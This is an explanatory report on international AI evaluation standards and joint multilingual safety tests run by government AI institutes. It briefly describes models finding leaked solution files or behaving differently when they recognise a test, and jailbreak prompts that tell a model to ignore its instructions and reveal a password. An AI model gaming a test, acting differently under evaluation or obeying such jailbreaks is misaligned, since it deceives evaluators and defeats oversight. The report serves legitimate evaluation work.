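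The report covers differentiated benchmarking, which means setting targets for each system according to its complexity and use. It compares two companies that estimate people's disposable income. One uses a simple statistical model to choose advertisements, and the other is a bank that uses a large neural network to decide on housing loans. It would be wasteful to hold the advertising model to the standard the bank's system needs, and reckless to hold both to the lower one. Somebody has to classify each system first, though, and vendors have an interest in describing their own products as low-impact.

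In an earlier draft, ISO/IEC (2024) also criticised most existing measures because they assess whether a system does its task correctly but neglect reliability, maintainability, usability and security. It warned that scores can be a poor guide to real use when datasets are biased or developers tune their models to leaderboards. National bodies voted on the final draft from 22 December 2025 to 16 February 2026, and it entered the publication stage the next day. The document is a Technical Report, which cannot impose requirements, so its criticisms will matter only if other committees act on them.

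ISO/IEC 23282 is more practical. It covers how to measure the quality of a language system's output, and according to ISO/IEC's abstract, it includes requirements on how testers implement the metrics and on the technical resources they use. These requirements are needed because rival vendors could truthfully advertise figures based on different metrics. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages to the retailer are complaints, and the chatbot labels 120 messages as complaints, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 75%, because 90 of its 120 complaint labels are correct. Its recall is 90%, because it caught 90 of the 100 complaints. Its accuracy is 96%, because it handled 960 of the 1,000 messages correctly.

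The German standards body DIN published its edition of the 23282 draft on 4 September 2026, and the Finnish comment period ran until 4 November (DIN, 2026). CEN and CENELEC are handling the same text in parallel as a draft European standard. 23282 is the only one of these ISO/IEC documents on course to become a full International Standard, and it focuses on whether a system's output is good enough for its function. A chatbot that writes fluent, accurate sentences could do well on such measures even if it leaks addresses.

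### Part 8: objectives without numbers

Part 8 comes closest to what the retailer needs. It covers systems that use generative AI to produce text from a text prompt, including chatbots, summarisers and tools that write code. According to ISO/IEC's project proposal, which the British standards body BSI opened for comment, the work is needed because testers assess these systems inconsistently and companies, including model developers, increasingly want standard methods. Part 2 applies to every kind of AI and is too general to meet that need.

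The project to write part 8 dates from 2025. Its proposal cites a joint exercise that government AI institutes ran in February of that year, and by November the published part 2 listed part 8 in the series. In June 2026, ISO still listed the project at the registration stage, though a working group had prepared a draft.

Singapore proposed the project and promoted it when it hosted the SC 42 plenary from 20 to 24 April 2026. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) lists expected attendance of more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, and calls part 8 "the first international standard of its kind" for testing generative AI. That description is generous, because ISO has registered part 8 as a Technical Specification, which ranks below an International Standard, and the ITU had approved a benchmark standard for foundation models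 13 months earlier. Part 8 may still be the first of its kind for finished applications such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them.

Ng Cher Pong, who heads Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, said that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). Ng expected standards for benchmarking and red teaming to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. Choy Sauw Kook of Enterprise Singapore added that writing a standard is only a start, because adoption depends on credible testing, certification and accreditation. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, whose models part 8 would cover, discussed gaps in AI standards at a side event in Singapore that week, on 21 April (AI Verify Foundation, 2026, *AI Assurance Exchange*).

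#### Red teaming and benchmarking together

The proposal treats red teaming and benchmarking as complementary. The drafters want to describe the strengths and limits of both, which would help a buyer who has a good benchmark score and nine red-team findings for the same system.

The part 8 proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. This excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses the model's outputs to reconstruct its training data. The stated reason is that governments and companies mostly red-team with prompts today. The limit keeps the project manageable, but a part 8 assessment could miss a chatbot's serious vulnerability to either attack. Part 7 has a wider scope and would be the natural place to cover these attacks.

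Part 8's drafters also plan to build on part 7 for red teaming and on 23282 for metrics, and to make some of 23282's text binding by reference. This avoids two committees defining the same metric differently, but a late change to 23282 could force changes in part 8.

#### Why leave the numbers out?

The most important choice in the proposal is to leave specific numbers out of Part 8. Part 8 will set out objectives, the concerns an assessment has to cover and how to approach the evaluation, but it "does not directly provide specific quantitative technical details". The proposal gives a minimum number of prompts as an example of such a detail.

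There is a good mathematical reason for not setting a minimum number of test prompts. If a chatbot fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts reveal no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs roughly 3/*p* prompts, which is about 750 for a fault that occurs once in 250 prompts and about 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000. The first test might be enough for a clothes shop, but a hospital might need the second, so any single minimum would be too high for one or too low for the other. A tester could also meet a minimum of 750 with 750 versions of the same question. National bodies will also find it easier to agree on objectives than on a number.

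Two firms could both conform to a standard of the kind the proposal describes and still report different results for the same chatbot. Suppose the chatbot leaks personal data in response to 0.4% of the prompts that ask for such data. Firm A covers every objective, documents its method and tries 50 prompts. It finds no leaks, but with so few prompts it had an 82% chance of finding none. Firm B covers the same objectives with 3,000 prompts and finds 12 leaks. A buyer who compares the reports will probably think they concern different products and that the first is safer.

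Firm A's result is compatible with a leak rate of almost 6%, about 15 times the true rate. Vendors usually choose and pay the tester, so a vendor would have good reason to hire Firm A.

Even if both firms used 3,000 prompts, their tests could differ. A could ask polite single questions, while B held long conversations in which the customer pretends to be a courier. They could also disagree about whether a postcode counts as a leak or only a full address does. The proposal promises results that others can compare, but coverage objectives alone will not make them comparable.

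As a compromise, the drafters could leave the number of prompts free but require every tester to report it, along with where the prompts came from, how the tester judged the answers and the smallest failure rate that the test would probably have caught. Firm A would then have to disclose that its test could easily have missed a leak rate of 1%, and few buyers would take "no leaks" at face value. Such a rule would fit within Part 8's planned scope, which already includes interpreting and documenting results. Whether the draft includes one will affect its usefulness more than anything it contains on prompt counts.

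### The ITU's benchmark for foundation models

The ITU was quicker. It registered its benchmark project in June 2024 and approved the result, F.748.44, on 16 March 2025, according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). Nine months is very fast for a formal standard. The ITU used its alternative approval process, a short procedure for technical texts.

F.748.44 describes a benchmark in terms of four elements:

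- the capabilities under test;
- the datasets, which hold the questions;
- the testing method;
- the testing tool, which runs the test.

ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* gives some detail on datasets, mentioning multiple-choice questions, subjective questions and levels of difficulty. The mix of easy and hard questions can change a score a lot. A model that gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right would score 88% on a test with four easy questions for every hard one, but 77.5% on a test with equal numbers. Two laboratories would need to use the same mix to compare their results.

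The Recommendation sets requirements for six abilities. The retailer might think of them like this:

| Ability | What it could mean for the retailer's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Recognising "it never came" as a complaint about delivery |
| Generation | Writing a clear and polite reply |
| Reasoning | Working out whether a return falls within 30 days |
| Knowledge | Knowing the usual rules on refunds |
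| Reliability | Giving dependable answers in ordinary use |
| Robustness | Coping with misspelt or misleading messages |

The two evaluation methods are automated and manual. Software can mark a multiple-choice answer against a key almost instantly and will give the same mark every time. Human judges have to decide whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful, and they cost more and often disagree. A laboratory that marks half its test by hand therefore needs written instructions for the judges, and preferably a check on how often they agree.

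F.748.44 has "benchmark" in its title, but ITU's table of contents lists requirements, methods and an appendix of use cases, with no annex of questions. The standard is closer to instructions for building a benchmark than to a finished one. Two laboratories could each write their own questions on the six abilities and publish quite different rankings of the same models.

#### A workflow for wider assessments

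F.748.77, approved on 14 December 2025, deals with assessment more generally and took much longer, nearly 28 months from registration. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) describes its workflow:

1. work out what the assessment needs to establish;
2. prepare the test environment and the datasets;
3. test the model;
4. analyse the results;
5. publish them, if the organisation wishes.

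The assessment dimensions are functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and real-world applicability. Security is a useful addition because it is not one of the six headings in F.748.44. Under the Recommendation, assessment tools should also produce consistent results, disclose their metrics and avoid favouring particular models. These expectations are sensible, but they are weaker for outsiders because the last step is optional. A vendor could follow the whole workflow and publish only the assessments it likes.

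#### The draft for agents

In May 2026 the ITU began work on a benchmark for AI agents, under the provisional name F.ACAIA-B. The ITU's *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to assess agents' general capabilities and task performance consistently and reproducibly. The target date is January 2028.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take actions. If the retailer's chatbot could issue refunds by itself, a tester would have to check what it did to the shop's accounts as well as what it wrote to the customer. The test environment would matter as much as the questions, since an agent may succeed with one version of the refund software and fail with the next. A standard published in 2028 will also have to suit agents that nobody has built yet, which is a strong reason to standardise the test's structure and update the tasks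 separately.

#### Who writes these texts, and who uses them?

The agent draft has two supporting members, the technology company Baidu and the telecoms operator China Mobile. Its five editors come from two Chinese institutes, CAICT and NGAI, according to the summary of the project's first meeting in ITU (2026). The ITU lists no supporting members for F.748.44, but the same summary lists Yuntao Wang, one of the standard's four editors, as CAICT staff. CAICT's Xiaofei Dong is an editor of both F.748.77 and the agent draft.

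The ITU meeting had 55 participants from nine countries, most of them online. SC 42's plenary ten days earlier was several times larger, but the comparison is a little unfair because the ITU meeting involved only one working party, which also dealt with video coding and image compression. Such a group can still write technically good texts, but fewer people from other countries have critiqued them, and a laboratory may be slower to adopt a test that nobody from its own country helped to write.

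There is little evidence that these standards are being used. The ITU intends F.748.44 to help companies analyse and improve their models and buyers choose between models, but in its descriptions of the standard it does not name any company or regulator that has used it. There is similarly little evidence of use for Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series, which is only a year old.

### Overlap, access and open benchmarks

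The two families overlap considerably. F.748.44 covers foundation models, while part 8 covers the systems that people build on them. The distinction is reasonable, because a retailer can add filters or a database that change how a model behaves. But testers of both would send text prompts and score the replies, and a chatbot vendor could end up testing similar abilities twice under different headings.

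Contact between the ITU and SC 42 has been patchy. The ITU lists SC 42 as a liaison for F.748.77 but lists no liaison for F.748.44. At the May 2026 meeting, the ITU group agreed to inform SC 42 about three of its new projects, on time-series generation, software development tools and robots. It informed only another ITU group about the agent benchmark. SC 42 does not seem to have followed the ITU's work closely either. The 2024 draft of TR 42106 reported that a search for "benchmarking" in the ITU's terminology database found nothing. The final draft, from December 2025, reports the same result, although the ITU had approved a benchmark standard in between.

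The ITU also has overlaps to resolve within its own work. ITU's *Artificial intelligence generated content* (2025), a Recommendation, includes a chapter on benchmarking generative models. ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025) already covers how to evaluate agents, and China's industry ministry is among its supporters. A different ITU study group handled the outcomes of a workshop on AI benchmarking in Geneva on 10 July 2026. *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, describes the workshop's themes as monitoring models for declining performance and using AI to write and run tests. Two Russian speakers at the workshop presented a Central Asian "sandbox" for AI benchmarking. Only ITU members can read the official outcomes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the participants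 discussed a common benchmark.

The finished standards differ in price. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34 pages of part 2, and a tester who wants to conform also needs the two 29119 standards that it makes binding. Anyone can download F.748.44 and F.748.77 from the ITU for free. The price hardly matters to a certification company, but a university group or a small firm might well choose the free text. Before approval, ISO's texts are in some ways more open than the ITU's. The ITU restricts its drafts to members, while national bodies invite public comments on ISO's proposals and drafts, and shops sell some of the drafts.

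Neither ISO/IEC testing document that cites open benchmarks requires their use. MLCommons, which has its own method for converting benchmark results into safety grades, reports that parts 2 and 3 both cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. It also announced that both parts had reached the publication stage, but part 3 had not yet done so. The documents' lists of binding references confirm that the benchmarks are only examples. Part 2 lists two software testing standards, and the first draft of part 3 lists one document on AI terminology and another on quality evaluation. Part 3 discusses benchmarking in an annex that the drafters marked "informative", so the discussion imposes no requirements.

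MLCommons argues that citing open benchmarks helps start-ups and university laboratories run the same tests as large companies without paying licence fees. A citation does make a benchmark easier to find and gives it some authority. But a tester can conform to part 2 without running any of MLCommons' benchmarks, and a vendor that scores badly on one can choose another. One argument for keeping the benchmarks optional is that a compulsory set of questions would soon leak or go out of date. A standard could instead require testers to use some open benchmark that meets stated conditions on maintenance, secrecy of test questions and reporting. MLCommons could help draft such conditions, since it is contributing to part 8, where it hopes to help define what makes a benchmark useful.

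## How do government AI institutes try to make test results comparable?

The ISO, IEC and ITU texts leave many choices to the tester, such as how to word prompts and how many attempts to allow. Government AI institutes face these choices whenever they test a model. Their international network published a list of agreed principles in February 2026 and a practical guide for outside testers in July. Two laboratories that follow the guide could still report different scores for the same model, but their records should show why. The guide covers only one kind of test and doesn't explain how to interpret the results.

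### From safety to measurement

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. The Network still had its ten founding members in July 2026. China is not a member, but the US institute has evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

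By February 2026 the Network had taken its present name, which refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a new focus on the science behind evaluation. The US member had already dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

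Members can agree on measurement more easily than on safety, but agreeing on how to measure doesn't settle which results should cause concern, and neither did the Paris Declaration. Members have different reasons for taking part. UK AISI emphasises trust and adoption, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI's participation is meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

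### Eight points of agreement

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members, along with companies and technical organisations, in San Diego during NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The Network published the points of agreement on 13 February 2026. In plainer words, evaluators should:

1. decide what an evaluation is for before running it;
2. explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
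3. match the test conditions to the purpose, which may be to find the best a model can do or to see how it performs in ordinary use;
4. check their own work, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model received and produced;
5. describe each evaluation separately in the report;
6. make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
7. state how uncertain the results are and test under realistic conditions;
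8. consider different languages and cultures.

NIST called this consensus preliminary, and most of it is hard to dispute. The third point matters most for comparing scores. A tester measuring the most a model can do will adjust the prompts until it performs well, while one measuring what customers will experience will use the finished product's prompts. Both are following the Network's advice, but they will probably get different scores.

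Britain, which coordinates the Network in 2026, promised to lead the work of turning the eight points into detailed guidance. Members have also run the same tests in several countries and published their own answers to some questions left open in San Diego.

### The US draft behind the guide

On 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network published its eight points, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2 as a draft for public comment. The Network's July guide builds on this draft and refers readers to it for more detail at most steps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They are mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI, and draw on CAISI's work with US companies.

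The US draft covers three stages of an evaluation: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The last stage includes statistical analysis, sharing data and qualifying any claims, according to the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) by Princeton University researchers. The Network's guide has no separate section for analysis and reporting.

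The Princeton researchers liked the draft's structure but thought NIST had paid too little attention to reliability, which includes whether a system gives the same result each time. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Accuracy had risen steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability had improved only slightly. The draft presented the number of trials mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

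NIST also published a statistical companion, AI 800-3, in February 2026. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its expected accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Running the same 1,000 questions ten times gives a more precise benchmark score, but the model could still do worse on similar questions outside the benchmark.

NIST did not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, eight months after comments closed on 31 March. Its news page listed newer drafts but no final text, although the page isn't a complete record. The Network's guide cites the January draft, so testers who follow its references are relying on a text that NIST may still change.

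### The Network's guide, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Best Practice*, in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers.

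The guide deals mainly with models, not the products companies build on them. The retailer might hire a laboratory to choose between two language models for its chatbot.

#### Setting the objective and choosing a benchmark

The laboratory first writes down why it is testing. It then defines the measurement construct, the specific ability it wants to measure. "Good at customer service" would be too vague, so the laboratory might choose "applies a written refund policy correctly to a customer's message" and split that into parts, such as finding the purchase date and counting the days. The guide recommends measuring such parts separately, since a model may interpret the policy correctly but miscount the days.

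The laboratory also has to justify the link between the test and the real task. A school arithmetic benchmark might predict how well a model counts days, but the laboratory would need evidence before using it to test refund decisions. Scores from people or other AI systems can help interpret the result, because a score of 70% means something different if experienced staff score 72% than if they score 99%.

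Next, the laboratory surveys the public benchmarks. Inspect and Moonshot, two software packages for running evaluations, include many of them. The laboratory records what each candidate benchmark is meant to measure, reads some of the questions and checks whether they could have leaked into training data. It also checks for saturation, where the best models all score too highly for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

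The number of questions matters too. Suppose the two models score 87% and 81% on 1,000 questions. Assuming their results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the six-point difference is about three points, so the lead is probably real. With 250 questions, the margin is more than six points, and the lead could be luck. Comparing the models question by question would usually narrow the margin.

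Errors in a benchmark's answer key can distort results even when testers are careful. The Princeton researchers found that τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, graded some correct answers as wrong, which made some systems look overconfident.

Lastly, the laboratory has to decide whether software should mark the answers. The Network warns that automation can lead testers to focus on abilities that are easy to score. If a language model marks the answers, the laboratory should compare a sample of its marks with human ones.

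#### Designing the protocol

A protocol is the full test procedure, from choosing the questions to scoring the answers. The Network takes three design principles from the US draft: comparability, external validity and cost control.

Comparability depends on how the laboratory scores the answers and how it generates them. The scoring rules should always be the same. If one marker accepts "you'll get your money back soon" and another requires a date, the retailer's results will depend more on the markers than on the models.

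Generation covers the prompts and settings used to produce the answers, and the right choice depends on what the test is meant to find out. Suppose model A works best when the refund policy comes at the start of the prompt, and model B when it comes at the end. With the policy at the start for both, A scores 86% and B scores 74%. With the best prompt for each, A still scores 86%, but B scores 85%. A retailer that can't change its existing prompt should use the first pair of scores and choose A. A retailer with engineers who can adapt the prompt should use the second pair, and might choose B if it is cheaper. A report that gave only one pair without describing the prompts would mislead one of these retailers.

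External validity means that results hold outside the test, so the laboratory should use the kind of messages that customers send, including long and angry ones. This can conflict with comparability, because a realistic test for a clothes shop will differ from one for a bank. The more closely each laboratory imitates its own client's business, the less it can compare its scores with those of other laboratories.

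Cost control means choosing enough questions and repeated trials to get a useful answer without exhausting the budget. The Network says it is an open question which of its recommendations a small laboratory should drop first.

#### Eliciting what the model can do

The US draft also treats performance optimisation as a design principle. The Network calls this capability elicitation and gives it a longer, separate section. When eliciting capabilities, a tester may search for a model's maximum ability or try to reproduce the performance that the retailer would get in practice.

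The laboratory experiments by changing an instruction, the format or a setting, rerunning some questions and recording the effect. It risks fitting the prompt to the benchmark. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on the same 250 questions, and the model's true success rate is 80% with every prompt. If chance affects each prompt's score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the model's success rate by about five percentage points.

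To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, which the laboratory reads closely to see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for trying out prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the laboratory uses only for the final score.

These shares are rules of thumb. A laboratory that saves a quarter of a 1,000-question benchmark for the final score bases that score on only 250 questions, and with so few, the six-point lead could be luck. The Network notes that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a large tuning share.

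The laboratory should also record the settings that affect the answers:

- **Randomness.** A model can answer the same question differently each time. Setting its "temperature", which controls this variation, to zero doesn't remove all of it, because the provider's computers can introduce more.
- **Reasoning effort.** Many models do better when they work on a problem for longer, at a higher price.
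- **Provider.** Two companies may serve the same model with different limits on the length of the input, or in a compressed form that performs worse.
- **Safeguards.** A model that refuses a question gets no credit for being able to answer it, so the report should say whether the safeguards were on and whether the tester tried to get round them.

#### Running, logging and debugging

The laboratory numbers each version of its test code and starts with small runs to catch mistakes before the full test. It should keep complete logs, including what the model received, what it answered and how any AI judge marked the answer. It also records the exact version of the model and the code used. Without these records, nobody could tell whether a score changed because of the model or the test.

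Some faults don't show in the average score. A model may search for the answers online or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. It may also behave differently because something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. The Network recommends reading transcripts, especially of failures and strange answers, and using software to scan the rest. It advises testers to report any comments showing that the model recognised the test, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

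The laboratory should also compare its early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, because the provider may be serving a faulty copy of the model. This comparison is sensible but slightly risky for a tester that is supposed to be independent, because a laboratory that looks for errors only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to make corrections that bring the two scores closer together. Checking some of the results that agree would be safer.

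### How one model can score 40% or 92%

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each question in a benchmark on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. Laboratory A allows one attempt and reports a score of 40%. Laboratory B allows five and counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance that all five fail is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%, so B reports about 92%.

Testers call B's measure pass@5, and the general form pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A third laboratory that required at least three of five attempts to succeed would report about 32%, and a fourth that averaged the five attempts would report 40%, like A. To compare results, readers therefore need to know how each laboratory combined its attempts, as well as how many it made.

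Each of these scores could be useful. A customer usually asks the retailer's chatbot once, so 40% is the relevant figure. For a programmer whose software can test five solutions and keep one that works, 92% is more relevant. It is also the better guide to what an attacker could do with five tries.

If B discloses that it allowed five attempts and counted any success, a reader can work backwards from 92% to 40% per attempt. But this works only if all the questions are equally hard for the model. Three models could each average 40% per attempt and have quite different scores under B's rule:

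| The model's chance of solving each question | Score with one attempt | Score with five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on every question | 40% | 92% |
| 0.8 on half the questions, 0 on the rest | 40% | 50% |
| 1 on 40% of the questions, 0 on the rest | 40% | 40% |

The Princeton researchers made a similar point about reliability. If a system always fails on the same tasks, its owner can identify them and send them to a person, but that isn't possible if it fails on different tasks each time.

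To reconcile the two reports without assuming anything about difficulty, a reader needs to know:

- the number of attempts and the rule for combining them;
- whether the model received any feedback between attempts;
- the result of every attempt on every question;
- whether the laboratories used the same model version, questions, prompts, settings and scoring.

The reader could then count only B's first attempts and get a score close to A's 40%. But they couldn't calculate B's score from A's results, because A never made the other four attempts.

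Under the Network's guide, both laboratories should document the number of trials and the rule for combining their results, and should keep full logs, though not necessarily publish them. The US draft goes a little further and suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions. A table of question numbers with passes or failures could do this without revealing the questions.

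Disclosure also doesn't stop a laboratory from trying both methods and choosing the one that gives the better result. Preregistration would make that harder, because the laboratory would fix its methods before collecting any results. The Network calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations, but only in the guide's glossary.

### A single tester with hidden questions

NIST is also trying to reduce the need to reconcile results from different tests. In AITE, a programme it announced in July 2026, it runs the tests itself on questions that developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026). NIST gives every model the same questions and scores the answers the same way, and the questions are less likely to leak into training data.

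Participation is voluntary, and the first of four phases accepts only a few outside models and tasks. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results. Even if the programme grew, other countries would have to trust a US agency's choice of questions without seeing them.

### What the guide leaves out

The guide doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret results. A laboratory can therefore follow every step and still have no guidance on whether 87% is good enough for handling refunds. The Network also excludes these kinds of evaluation:

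- red teaming and other tests of safeguards;
- tests of AI agents, although much of the advice also applies to them;
- expert assessments of whether a system can do specialised professional work;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people with a task compared with, for example, an internet search;
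- open-world evaluations, an emerging field.

The laboratory could measure how well each model applies the retailer's refund policy, but the guide wouldn't help it find out whether customers can trick the chatbot into revealing an address. Capability tests also don't measure propensity. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A model may know the correct dose of a drug and still answer a question about it in a way that puts someone at risk, which a high score for medical knowledge would not reveal.

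The eight points of February 2026 included languages and cultures, but the July guide has no step for them. Two laboratories could follow the guide, test the same model only in English and agree on a score that is of little use to a Spanish-speaking customer. Costa Rica's representative warned about this kind of false reassurance in Geneva that July.

The institutes are working on some of the other gaps. UK AISI says the Network will next develop best practices with particular attention to agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the US institute's draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, which the institute released on 24 November 2026 and which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. AI 800-2 was also a US draft when the Network began building on it.

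## What happened when several countries ran the same tests?

Members of the Network ran three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025 to learn what goes wrong when several countries share a test. Scores changed with the language of the question, the grader and the software around the model, and in some cases changing the grader affected scores more than changing the model. Usually one institute ran the models while the others translated questions and graded answers, so the evidence is much better on translation and grading than on whether two laboratories would report the same score.

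### The first trials

In November 2024 the US and British AI safety institutes published test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two ran "separate but complementary tests". Separate tests cover more than one test run twice, but they can't show whether two testers would get the same result.

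In a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, one of which covered fourteen languages. Their experts met weekly and recorded the prompts and settings they chose. At least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the Network accepted this because it wanted to learn how to run a test jointly, not to produce new results.

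| Exercise | Published | Who ran the models | Test material | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Three public benchmarks | Benchmark scoring |
| Multilingual | February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | People and one AI model |
| Agents: leaks and fraud | July 2025 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | People and two AI models |
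| Agents: cybersecurity | July 2025 | UK, EU, Australia | 119 hacking puzzles, ten attempts each | Success or failure on each puzzle |

### The same questions in ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, and the Network published a first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, on 10 February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

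Of the 699 prompts, 400 came from MLCommons and covered privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another 48 came from a Japanese dataset on private and sensitive information. The other 251 were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to break its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them and reveal a password. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable the harm. People at each institute graded answers in one to three languages, and a third AI model graded them too. When the human and the model disagreed, the human grade counted.

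The graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Results were worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, though, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

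The average scores hid differences between types of test. In French, both models scored within about one percentage point of their English results overall, but they did 6 to 8 points better than in English on the Japanese dataset's private-information questions and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks.

The languages also didn't all get the same test. Canada translated only 148 of the prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, and neither set included jailbreaks, the hardest category, so a good score in those languages would partly reflect their absence. Vij and colleagues say they may have left partly tested languages out of the overall figures, which helps, but it means "ten languages" overstates how much a reader can compare.

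#### What translation did to the questions

Small choices by translators and graders sometimes changed what a prompt tested. One prompt contained the English word "Hello", which became "Helo" in the Malay version, and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" isn't an English word. The English version of another prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". The grader for Cantonese applied Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016, so a prompt written to test respect for copyright no longer tested it.

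The models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, so its "Telugu safety score" would mostly measure the safety of its English answers. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin.

Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, and the rest to graders. That is fairly reassuring about the graders but less so about the translators, because a mistranslated question can also change what a model writes.

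### How many unsafe answers did the AI judge miss?

Using a model to grade the answers is cheap and would let every country apply the same grader. In the multilingual exercise, the model's labels differed from human labels 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages.

These percentages are hard to interpret alone because graders also recorded whether each answer was a refusal. In French, people and the judge agreed on acceptability 97% of the time and disagreed mostly about refusals. Disagreeing about whether a polite deflection counts as a refusal is less serious than missing a leak.

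Japan published the full counts for its 400 MLCommons prompts, which allow a better check:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, answers the judge also rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptability rate according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptability rate according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, but it missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of the second's. It also shrank the gap between the two models from almost 13 points to 7.5. If one laboratory graded by machine and another by hand, their scores for the same answers could differ by ten points even if both described their methods honestly.

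The judge's most common mistake was to accept answers because they included a warning. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The model advised legal caution and then explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because it helped with the request.

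Human graders weren't a perfect reference either. South Korea's four reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Japan's team pointed out that graders could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had marked it. Seeing the judge's marks may have influenced some graders, in which case the true disagreement between graders and the judge is larger than the figures above.

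### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise tested agents, and the Network published its first results around a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The same nine members took part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of how the institutes divided the work, notes that the United States did not.

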